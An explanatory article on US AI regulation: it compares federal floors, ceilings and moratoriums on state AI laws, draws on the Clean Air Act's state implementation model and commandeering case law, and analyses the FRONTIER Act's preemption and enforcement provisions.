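# Cooperative federalism for US AI regulation: a federal floor with state implementation

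## What Congress can do about state AI laws

Under cooperative federalism, US states help to carry out a programme within a framework that federal law sets. Some legal scholars and policy analysts want to apply this approach to artificial intelligence. Congress would write minimum standards for AI, state agencies would do much of the work of applying them, and states could adopt stricter rules. Much of the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, works roughly this way. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on AI, and state legislatures have written most of the country's AI-specific rules.

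A state does not need federal permission to regulate AI. Under the Tenth Amendment, the states keep the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), a report for the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, lists running elections, licensing professionals and protecting public health and safety among these powers. The main limit is the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, under which valid federal law prevails over state law. This displacement of state law is called preemption. Congress can name the state laws it means to displace, and the reach of the preemption then depends on the wording of the statute, as the legal and policy journal Just Security explains. Courts can also find preemption that is not written into a statute, either because a state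 law conflicts with a federal one or because Congress has taken over a whole field.

The Constitution limits what Congress may order states to do, and some scholars think a bare ban on state AI laws would be invalid for this reason. Even where Congress has not legislated, courts can strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause.

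### Two questions about a federal standard

Arguments about preemption often merge two questions that Congress can answer separately: whether a state may go beyond the federal standard, and who carries that standard out. Carrying it out means reviewing companies' plans, inspecting the companies and taking violators to court.

Suppose Congress required developers, the companies that build AI models, to report serious safety incidents within ten days. If that rule were a federal floor, or national minimum, a state could require reports within three days, but the federal rule would override a state law that allowed thirty. If it were a federal ceiling, a standard that states may not exceed, it would override the three-day law too. A moratorium is blunter. It bans states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set period. Congress can impose one with or without federal rules to replace the state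 laws. Without federal rules, developers might have no duty to report any incidents until the moratorium ended.

| Arrangement | May states go beyond the federal standard? | Who carries the standard out? |
|---|---|---|
| No federal law | There is no standard to exceed; each state sets its own rules | Nobody; each state enforces its own laws |
| Moratorium | No, for a set period | Nobody, unless Congress also passes federal rules |
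| Federal ceiling | No | Usually federal agencies, though Congress can let states enforce it |
| Federal floor enforced from Washington | Yes | Federal agencies; states enforce only their own additional laws |
| Federal floor with state implementation | Yes | State agencies under federal supervision, with federal regulation where a state has no adequate programme |

Only the last row is cooperative federalism in the full sense, because it has states carry out federal law. A federal floor alone does not do this. Congress sets a national minimum wage, for example, and the US Department of Labor enforces it. Many states require employers to pay more, but they do so under their own laws and do not run the federal programme. If states implemented a federal AI law, a state agency would review a developer's safety plan against the federal standard, and a federal agency would check the state's work.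 So a politician who promises a "federal floor" for AI has said that California may go further, but not whether California's agencies would help implement the federal law.

### How many state laws there are

For now the country has no federal AI standard, only what both industry and the White House call a patchwork of differing state laws. In the newest count of enacted laws, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026), who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, found that 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, 2026. States had enacted 121 by the same point in 2025, and 159 across 46 states by the end of that year. The total for 2026 will certainly be higher than 109. California had enacted nothing by July and has since passed several bills on chatbots and digital replicas, according to Jones (2026), in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding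 State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*, a December press release from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group.

Far more bills are introduced than enacted, and people who want to convey the size of the problem tend to quote the larger number. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states this session in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But most bills die. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, reports in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that 1,208 were introduced in 2025 and 144 enacted. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) objected for this reason to treating bills as though they were already a patchwork of laws.

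Even the enacted laws are hard to count. The Consumer Federation, using a broader database, found 219 signed in 2025 by mid-August. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) lists only 20 that had become law or passed both chambers, out of 210 bills that could affect how private companies build or use AI. This tenfold difference comes mostly from definitions. CCIA's *State Landscape Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, treats bills that set up study groups and task forces as a type of AI measure, though CCIA welcomes these bills and they require nothing of companies. The narrow count is the better guide to whether companies face clashing duties. Engine objects to those duties more than to the total number of laws, since a startup with users in a dozen states can face a dozen sets of obligations.

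State legislatures have also turned from broad AI laws to laws on narrower subjects. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of people by automated systems, once looked like a model for other states. The state's legislators have since cut it back sharply, and Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad laws of that type. In the first half of 2026, fourteen states enacted laws on companion chatbots or similar products, eight under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control. At least six new laws restrict health insurers' use of AI.

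A smaller group of state laws covers frontier models, the most capable AI systems. These laws have drawn much of the attention in Washington. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require developers to adopt safety frameworks, assess severe risks and report critical incidents to regulators. Illinois legislators followed in 2026 with a bill that adds yearly audits by outside firms.

### Federal attempts to displace them

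Between May 2025 and June 2026, Republicans in Congress, the White House and finally a bipartisan group in the House made five moves to displace state AI laws, none of which produced a statute.

The first came closest to becoming law. In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which included a ten-year moratorium. Section 43201(c) would have barred states and localities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. Hung (2026) notes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the ban would have applied whether or not a state law conflicted with a federal one, and that it provided no federal oversight to replace the state laws it blocked. Supporters often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent. Alvarez responds that the earlier act blocked taxes on internet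 access, a single well-defined activity, while the moratorium would have covered employment, health care, housing and elections.

Senate Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass by simple majority as long as its provisions concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which pays for internet connections. The bill added $500 million to that programme, but by Alvarez's reading the revised text probably put the whole $42.5 billion at stake. The bill also barred state laws that "regulate" AI while allowing those that "facilitate" it, a distinction that courts would have struggled to apply. The Senate version dropped the House's exemption for criminal law, a change that could have stopped Utah from enforcing a new statute on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.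 Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee tried a five-year compromise, but Blackburn then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, and the package became law without it three days later.

Hung treats the 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium as a clear rejection of federal efforts to silence the states. Alvarez, who also opposed the moratorium, is more cautious, and argues that it failed because of how its sponsors had to write it, not because nearly every senator opposes a ban on state AI laws. Senator Blackburn's explanation supports the cautious reading. She said that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal protections for children and for online privacy, and described those future federal laws as preemptive. The vote is good evidence that senators oppose a moratorium that offers nothing in return, but it provides little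 evidence of how they would vote on preemption that comes with a federal standard.

The second attempt came that November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that, according to House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, Republican leaders were considering a ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of the annual defence bill. Trump endorsed the idea the next day and called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". Outside reconciliation, the measure would have needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats. It also failed. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, counts at least two failed attempts at a moratorium in Congress before the president acted alone.

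Trump did so on December 11, 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which appears in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An executive order directs federal agencies. It is not a statute, and this one displaces no state AI law by its own terms. Instead, Trump told officials to look for leverage in laws that already exist:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
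- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws and make the states concerned ineligible for some remaining BEAD money, as far as federal law allows. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their own grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its existing ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs.

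The order also directed White House advisers to draft a preemption bill for Congress. The bill was to leave in place state laws on child safety, most state laws on data centres, and state laws on the states' own purchase and use of AI.

Babwah Brennen's figures suggest that the pressure had at most a modest effect without a statute behind it. Ten fewer states had enacted AI laws by July 2026 than a year earlier, but ten of the states without one had not finished their sessions. Republican-controlled states had legislated almost as often as Democratic ones (61 per cent against 69). States without a law had more broadband money at stake on average ($920.9 million against $742.2 million), but that comparison would reverse if California alone enacted one. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives another possible cause for the turn towards narrower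 bills: governors vetoed or derailed earlier, wider bills because they thought them too hard on the industry.

On March 20, 2026, the White House released the recommendations that the order called for, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They do not bind Congress (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). According to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* (2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but to let states keep their laws on fraud, consumer protection, child protection and zoning, and control their own use of AI. The National Governors Association's *In Summary* adds that the White House preferred relying on existing sector regulators to creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI.

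This is closer to a ceiling than to a moratorium, but it is unclear how much state regulation it would allow. "Undue burden" comes from dormant Commerce Clause cases and, as Just Security notes, has no settled meaning in preemption law. Judges would have to decide, statute by statute, which state laws remained valid.

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the most detailed version so far, a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they had not yet introduced as a bill. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not state laws on how people use or deploy them. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it included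 federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, which the draft defines as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The draft fits no single row of the table. For three years, states could not have gone beyond its federal rules on development. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attacked the draft for this. But Trahan's office said that state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards taken from the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which would have given states a part in carrying out the federal rules.

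Opponents of these measures had meanwhile begun to describe an alternative. In November 2025, two days after Scalise's announcement, Alvarez urged Congress to set "a strong federal floor of protections" and let states go further, with the Clean Air Act as a model. Alvarez does not say whether state agencies would administer the federal rules. Hung goes further towards a shared system and explicitly argues for cooperative federalism. Hung's proposal includes federal baselines, joint rulemaking, waivers that let a state depart from a federal rule, and conditional preemption, in which Congress lets states choose between regulating to federal standards and having federal regulation displace their own.

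Congress did not move quickly on any of this. In late September 2026, the only AI measure it could plausibly pass before the November elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). The federal floor reached Congress that November in the outline of the FRONTIER Act.

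## How the Clean Air Act divides the work

People who want a federal floor for AI often cite the Clean Air Act, as Alvarez does, but the Act contains two different arrangements with the states. For pollution from factories and power plants, Congress set a floor and gave state agencies most of the work. For new cars, it barred states from setting their own emission standards but made an exception for California.

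### From a national standard to a local permit

Ground-level ozone, the main ingredient of smog, is a good example of how the Act works because it is rarely emitted directly. It forms when sunlight acts on nitrogen oxides and organic vapours from power plants, factories, vehicles, paints and solvents. When a state has too much ozone, the Act mostly lets the state decide which of these sources should cut back.

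Under section 109 of the Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets a national air quality standard for ozone. Since 2015, the standard has limited ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion, averaged over eight hours. Because the standard applies to outdoor air and not to any one smokestack, each state must meet it but can choose how.

Each state then has three years to adopt a state implementation plan under section 110. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative Federalism and the Clean Air Act* (2025), the plan must set out the mix of federal, state and local measures that will meet the standard. One state might put most of the burden on power plants, while another might require regular exhaust tests for cars already on the road. Every plan must include enforceable emission limits, air monitoring and a permit system, and must deal with pollution that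 drifts into other states.

EPA must approve a state's plan if it meets the Act's requirements, even if EPA officials would have chosen different measures. If the plan falls short, EPA must reject all or part of it. After approval, the state's agency writes permits that limit what each large plant may emit, inspects the plants and penalises owners who break the limits. EPA can also enforce the approved limits.

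### What happens when a state fails

Suppose EPA rejects a state's ozone plan on January 1, 2027. The rejection starts a "sanctions clock", which also starts if a state submits no adequate plan or fails to carry out an approved one.

If the state has not fixed the problem within 18 months, by July 2028, EPA must make it harder to build or expand large plants in areas that exceed the ozone standard. Companies there normally have to offset a plant's new emissions with cuts elsewhere, at a ratio between 1:1 and 1.5:1. The sanction raises the ratio to 2:1, so a factory that adds 100 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs 200 tons of cuts. After another six months, in January 2029, EPA must also block federal money for most transport projects in those areas.

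By then EPA must also issue a federal implementation plan, unless the state has corrected its own. Under a federal plan, EPA regulates the state's polluters directly, so a state cannot exempt its industries from the national standard by doing nothing. However, this federal backstop depends on EPA's willingness to use it. Writing a federal plan takes a lot of time and staff, and the Congressional Research Service notes that EPA has at times resisted doing so. Often the threat of sanctions is enough to make a state comply.

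### The right to be stricter

Section 116 lets states adopt limits tougher than the federal ones, but not weaker ones. In *Union Electric v. EPA* (1976), the Supreme Court showed how far this right extends. Missouri's plan limited sulphur dioxide from three coal-fired power plants that Union Electric ran around St. Louis. The company argued that EPA should not have approved the plan, because the limits were too expensive and the technology to meet them did not exist.

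The Court ruled that EPA had no power to reject a state plan on those grounds. A state that wants cleaner air than federal law requires may force companies to develop new technology, and even accept the loss of an industry that cannot comply. Union Electric could still argue about cost, but only to Missouri's regulators and courts. Because the strict limits were part of an approved plan, EPA could enforce them too, so a state that goes beyond the federal floor can get federal help enforcing its stricter limits.

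### New cars and California's waiver

Carmakers sell the same models across the country, and in the 1960s Congress worried that they might have to meet up to fifty different standards. A federal appeals court later described the fear as one of "an anarchic patchwork of federal and state regulatory programs". Federal law has therefore forbidden states since 1967 to "adopt or attempt to enforce any standard" for emissions from new motor vehicles, which makes the federal standard a ceiling as well as a floor.

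California got an exception because it had started to control exhaust about a decade before Congress did. One of the state's senators promised that California would serve the country as "a testing agent for various types of controls". To use the exception, California must first determine that its standards, taken together, protect public health at least as well as the federal ones. It then asks EPA for a waiver. Raether (2020), in *Commandeering, Preemption, and Vehicle Emissions Regulation Post-Murphy v. NCAA*, stresses how little discretion EPA has at this point. The agency must grant the waiver unless it finds one of these defects:

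- California's determination is arbitrary.
- The state does not need its own standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions".
- The standards conflict with the Act's requirements for federal car standards, such as those on how much notice manufacturers get.

Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards without their own waiver, provided that they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. States cannot write a third version, which makes the US what the legal scholar Jody Freeman called a "two-car" country. By May 2025, seventeen states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's standards. California's air regulator estimates that the states following these standards account for about 40 per cent of new car registrations.

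For decades the system was fairly stable. EPA granted California more than 100 waivers and refused only one outright, a request to limit greenhouse gases from cars. It denied that request in 2007 and approved it in 2009. But waivers have become more vulnerable to changes of president. The first Trump administration withdrew part of a 2013 waiver in 2019, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

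### Congress against the waivers

In February 2025 EPA tried a new approach by sending Congress three waivers that the Biden administration had granted and calling them "rules". Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, Congress can cancel a new agency rule by simple majority. The largest waiver let California require that all new passenger vehicles sold there be zero-emission by 2035. Another let the state require truck manufacturers to sell a growing share of zero-emission models, and the third let it limit nitrogen oxides from heavy truck engines.

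EPA had said for decades that a waiver is not a rule, because it decides one state's request. The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on such questions, and the Senate parliamentarian agreed with EPA's earlier position. Senate Republicans voted to proceed anyway. President Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025, so EPA may not issue substantially the same waivers again unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

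California and ten other states sued the same day in federal court in northern California. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *California v. United States* presents the main argument against them, that courts cannot review whether Congress followed the Congressional Review Act. Judge Haywood Gilliam seemed partly persuaded at a hearing in February 2026. He said that some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge" from an appeals court precedent, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. But he also saw "some irregularity" in how Congress had acted, Vadum (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Grapples With California Emissions Standards Repealed by Congress*. The case was still undecided in early November 2026.

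Meanwhile, EPA sent Congress four more waivers in June 2026, the oldest from 2009, and another two in July. This time California won the first ruling. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that EPA's accounts of what it had done were incompatible, because it told Congress that the waivers were rules but told the court that it had merely sent a report and reclassified nothing. Howell blocked the submission of the four waivers at issue on September 2, as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress*.

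The injunction is preliminary, and Senate Republican leaders asked an appeals court on November 4 to overturn the ruling. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time under its own rules to repeal these waivers, according to Shepardson's *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* (2026). Repeal would have barred California indefinitely from regulating tailpipe emissions.

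The dispute matters for anyone copying the Act, because its two ways of letting states set stricter standards are not equally secure. California's car standards depend on EPA's permission, which Congress has now cancelled three times by simple majority. A state that sets stricter limits on its factories relies on section 116 itself, which Congress could remove only by amending the Act, and that would ordinarily take 60 votes in the Senate. An AI law that let states exceed the federal standard only by waiver, as part of Hung's proposal would, could expose them to the same kind of cancellation.

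### Why the arrangement is constitutional

Section 110 tells each state to adopt a plan, and in the 1970s EPA treated this as an order. When state plans fell short, the agency issued regulations that required states to pass and enforce particular pollution laws. Several states sued, and appeals courts struck the regulations down. By the time the dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1977, EPA had conceded that it could not require states to adopt such laws. Today, a state that refuses to write a plan faces sanctions and federal regulation, but no court will order its legislature to act.

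This choice keeps the scheme within the Constitution. The Supreme Court approved a similar arrangement for coal mining in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A federal law set standards for strip mines and let each state decide whether to run its own programme to meet them. If a state declined, the federal government would bear the full burden of regulating its mines. Virginia and a group of coal companies argued that this invaded the state's powers under the Tenth Amendment. The Court disagreed. Since Congress could have regulated the mines by itself and displaced state law entirely, it could take the milder step of letting states regulate if they met federal standards, which is known as conditional preemption.

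Congress cannot remove the states' choice by ordering them to carry out a federal programme. Lawyers call such orders commandeering. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it, because Congress could not order states to do either. *Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule to state and local officials, holding that Congress could not require local police chiefs to run background checks on handgun buyers.

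*Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) held that the rule bars Congress from forbidding states to pass a law, as well as from ordering them to pass one. For two decades, many scholars had thought it covered only orders to act. The case concerned a 1992 statute that forbade states to authorise sports betting but did not make such betting a federal crime. New Jersey wanted to allow it at casinos and racetracks. The Court ruled for New Jersey, calling the distinction between the two kinds of order "empty".

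That created a puzzle, because preemption also limits what states can do. The Court answered that valid preemption must rest on a power the Constitution gives Congress, and must be best read as regulating private actors by imposing restrictions or granting rights. State law then yields to those restrictions or rights. A federal emission limit for a power plant plainly passes this test because it regulates the plant's owner, and so does a federal floor that requires AI developers to report incidents. Raether criticises the test as formalistic, since Congress can still take away just as much of a state's power by writing its law in the right form.

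Congress's other way to win a state's cooperation is money, and the limits on it are less exact. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 per cent of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The conditions on a grant must be clear, related to the purpose of the spending and not coercive. The Court found coercion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). States that refused to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, risked losing all their existing Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of an average state's budget.

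The Clean Air Act's highway sanction falls on the permitted side of this line. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld it in 2015, in *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA*. The court reasoned that a state without an adequate plan would lose only some of its federal money, a fairly small share of its budget, and that EPA would regulate if the state did not.

### Was the 2025 moratorium constitutional?

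The House's ten-year moratorium gave states no choice of this kind. David Rubenstein, a constitutional scholar at Washburn University, argues that it was "almost certainly an impermissible commandeering". His argument in *Federalism & Algorithms* applies *Murphy* directly. The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing their AI laws. It placed no duty on companies that build or use AI and gave them no explicit right to do either, and no other federal law regulated private AI in general. On this reading, the moratorium was only an order to the states. The national interest in a single market could not justify it, because courts do not weigh commandeering against its possible benefits.

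Supporters of a moratorium can point to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which was also phrased as a ban on state laws, in this case on airlines' prices, routes and services. *Murphy* treated it as valid. Rubenstein answers that the airline law belonged to a comprehensive federal scheme. That scheme allowed the Court to read the law as giving airlines a right to set their own fares, subject only to federal rules. If every ban on state laws counted as a right for the people those laws would have bound, Congress could always disguise commandeering as preemption.

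The best reply is *Moratoria After Murphy*, which Jared Riggs wrote as a law student at Yale. Riggs thinks broad preemption without federal rules would be a bad idea, but the paper's central claim is that a private right can be a right not to be subject to a certain kind of law. The airline act, for example, protects airlines from state laws about fares, routes and services. It does not let them offer any service they please, since state laws against prostitution still apply to them. A moratorium could likewise protect AI companies from state laws about AI.

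Riggs also denies that Congress must replace the state laws it preempts with federal rules. The Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause for lack of a federal regulatory scheme. Congress could, for example, pass a valid law that sets rules for drug labels and preempts state ones. If it later repealed its own rules but kept the preemption clause, it is hard to see how the repeal could turn that clause into an order to the states.

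Riggs's reading would not eliminate the rule in *Murphy*, though Rubenstein fears it would. The betting statute would still fail because it made states keep their restrictions on gamblers and freed nobody from any restriction, whereas the moratorium would have lifted restrictions from AI companies. Judges might also hesitate to adopt Rubenstein's reading because it could invalidate many other federal laws. Some tax scholars think *Murphy* already threatens about 110 federal provisions that limit state taxes. Tech Policy Press' *House Moratorium on State AI Laws Is Overbroad, Unproductive and Likely Unconstitutional* accepts that even the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which the moratorium's supporters cited as precedent, may be invalid.

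But the airline comparison has a weakness too. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI points out in *AI Federalism* (2025) that the 1978 act left most state aviation law alone, including rules on airport zoning, pilots' licences and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. He makes this point about policy, but it also bears on the constitutional question. An airline's right to set its own fares is specific, whereas a right to be free of almost every state law aimed at AI, with no federal rules in their place, looks much more like a ban on state legislation described as a right. The moratorium's constitutionality was therefore in serious doubt, though calling it "almost certainly" unconstitutional is too strong when the Supreme Court has not decided the question.

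Senator Cruz's version would have raised different problems, because it tied the ban to broadband money. Even if the whole $42.5 billion was at stake, as Alvarez thought likely, that averages less than $1 billion a state, far below a tenth of most states' yearly budgets, so a coercion claim like the one in *NFIB* would have been hard to win. The requirement that funding conditions be clear might have been a bigger obstacle, because the bill only vaguely distinguished laws that "regulate" AI from laws that "facilitate" it.

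Congress could avoid most of this dispute by drafting differently. Rubenstein accepts that an explicit federal right for private actors can support preemption if it is more than a by-product of the ban. Riggs advises sponsors to write such a right, for instance by making people immune from liability under new state AI laws. Congress could also regulate AI developers directly, as the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would have done. Ordinary preemption would then displace state laws that conflicted with those duties.

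## What a federal floor for AI would contain

A federal floor for AI could range from a single reporting deadline to a national network of state AI agencies. Rubenstein and Hung give the fullest academic accounts of the larger versions. The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress that now comes closest to a floor, is much narrower.

### Two academic designs

Rubenstein contrasts federalism "by default" with federalism "by design". By default, Congress does little, states fill the gap and courts settle the conflicts. By design, Congress decides who does what, and he offers it a menu of ways to involve the states:

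- **State enforcement of federal law:** state officials take companies to court for breaking federal AI rules.
- **Safety testing:** federal money pays for tests of AI systems.
- **Coordinated sandboxes:** federal and state regulators coordinate schemes in which companies try out products under supervision, with some rules relaxed.
- **Conditional grants:** states get money tied to the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a voluntary guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems.
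- **Conditional preemption:** the federal standard that participating states apply can be either a floor or a maximum.

These options differ greatly in how much administration they need. An attorney general's office that already sues companies under consumer law could enforce a federal AI rule with a few more lawyers. Conditional preemption needs state programmes, federal staff to review them and a federal backstop for states that decline. Congress would also still have to choose between a floor and a maximum, which is the main point in dispute between industry and the states.

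Rubenstein does not expect a large programme soon. He argues that national policy would require agreement on what AI regulation is for, and that the country is "nowhere close" to it. He thinks federalism by default will probably last for the foreseeable future. He recommends a mixture, with states acting alone on some problems and working with federal agencies on others.

Hung commits more firmly to one model, in which Congress would set baselines modelled on section 110 of the Clean Air Act. These would cover subjects such as accountability, nondiscrimination and explainability, which means that people can find out why a system reached a decision about them. States would fit their rules to local conditions and could add to the federal minimum. Hung also proposes waivers like those in Medicaid, and federal benchmarks with incentives for states to adopt model laws. Pilot programmes could test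 a rule before Congress made it permanent.

The baselines are the hardest part to turn into law. An air monitor can show whether a state meets the ozone standard, but explainability has no comparable measure. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to refuse loans. One state might require the bank to list the three facts that counted most against an applicant, while another might require it to say what income would have changed the result. Nobody could tell whether either state met the federal baseline until Congress or an agency defined the minimum. A law that only named explainability as a baseline would also leave open which agency would approve state plans and what would happen to a state without one.

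An AI waiver modeled on Medicaid's would make a state's freedom to experiment depend heavily on who held federal office, because the federal health secretary has broad discretion over Medicaid's main type of waiver. EPA, by contrast, has little discretion to refuse California's car waiver.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026, seven weeks after releasing their discussion draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill covers catastrophic risk, which it defines much as the June draft did, and omits most of the subjects that interest Hung, such as discrimination.

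Its duties apply to developers of frontier models. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), these are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. That is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The duties grow with the developer's size, and each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers above it in this table:

| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
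|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor each year to check compliance with it |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a federally licensed organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate, with reports at least every six months |

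A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the organisations that assess very large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could issue orders suspending work on a model, or its use, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals possible.

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

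- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks and how they manage them;
- audits and other outside checks of that work;
- reports to government about safety and security incidents.

On these subjects, the July bill set a ceiling. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists its targets as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, frontier safety measures that those states' legislatures had produced since 2025. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised "a uniform national standard" that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill's ban on state rules covered fewer subjects than the June draft's three-year ban, but it had no end date.

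Savings clauses would let states keep four kinds of law: general laws that do not target AI developers, rules on how people and businesses use or deploy AI, protections for children, and rules for their own purchase and use of AI. For example, a state could still require an employer to check a hiring system for racial bias, because that duty falls on the employer as deployer.

The line between developer and deployer is less clear than this example suggests. The bill counts as a developer any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, even for internal use, and exempts only those that are "solely" deployers, so a bank that trains its own fraud detector is both. The savings clause for deployment rules protects them only if they place no duties on developers about a model's development, training, evaluation or release. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency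 Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of whether the savings clauses for privacy and civil rights would hold if courts read "developer" broadly. The clauses would probably hold for most such laws, since section 9(b) covers only the three listed subjects, but a company could use the wording as grounds for a lawsuit.

### Where the July ceiling left gaps

The July bill's ban on state incident-reporting duties would have covered more models than its federal reporting duty. The federal duty applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the ban applies to incidents involving any AI model. If thieves stole a model trained with half the threshold amount of computing power, its developer would have no federal duty to report the theft, and no state could impose a reporting duty specifically on AI developers. The under secretary could raise the federal threshold but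 not lower it, so this gap could grow.

State duties could also disappear before their federal replacements began. The ban on state rules has no delayed start, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. But the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks.

A court could make such a gap permanent. The bill has no severability clause, the usual provision on what survives if a court strikes down part of a law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that a court might strike down the federal transparency duties but leave the ban on state rules in place. Developers would then in effect be protected by a moratorium in that subject, although Congress had never voted for one.

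### The November revision

On November 19, 2026, Trahan's office published a new section-by-section summary that replaces the ban with what it calls "floor preemption". This would let states keep laws that are more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

This would close most of the gaps in the July bill. If a federal duty has not taken effect, or a court has struck it down, almost any state duty protects people more than the federal law does. The same reasoning should save state rules for models below the federal threshold. But depending on the wording, a judge might compare a state law with the duties Congress wrote down, whether or not they were in force, or decide that Congress had deliberately left smaller developers unregulated.

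Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement that the full text would follow, but she had not released it by November 29, so nobody outside the negotiations could check the wording. Unpassed bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs in the next House, which Democrats will control. A federal floor would also not provide the uniformity that Obernolte promised in July.

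### What states would do under the bill

The July text gives states a role in enforcement. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' incident reports, audit reports and safety assessments. An attorney general who opted in could also sue a developer in the state's name for breaking the federal rules, and seek a court order and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

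Federal officials would keep control of these cases. A state would normally have to notify the US attorney general before suing, and the attorney general could join the case. If the federal government had already sued over the same violation, the state could not sue. If the federal government sued after the state, the state's case would pause and could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits.

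This is state enforcement of federal law, perhaps the least demanding of the options Rubenstein lists. It differs from state implementation under the Clean Air Act because states would not submit plans or run federal programmes. Under the federal law, a state agency could not approve a developer's safety framework, license an assessor or suspend a dangerous model. Opting in is voluntary, so it would not raise a commandeering problem, but the bill provides states no money for the work.

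If the November version keeps these provisions, the FRONTIER Act will set a floor that the federal government administers and states help enforce. This arrangement falls between a federal minimum wage and full cooperative federalism. If the final text drops the provisions, the Act will set only the floor.

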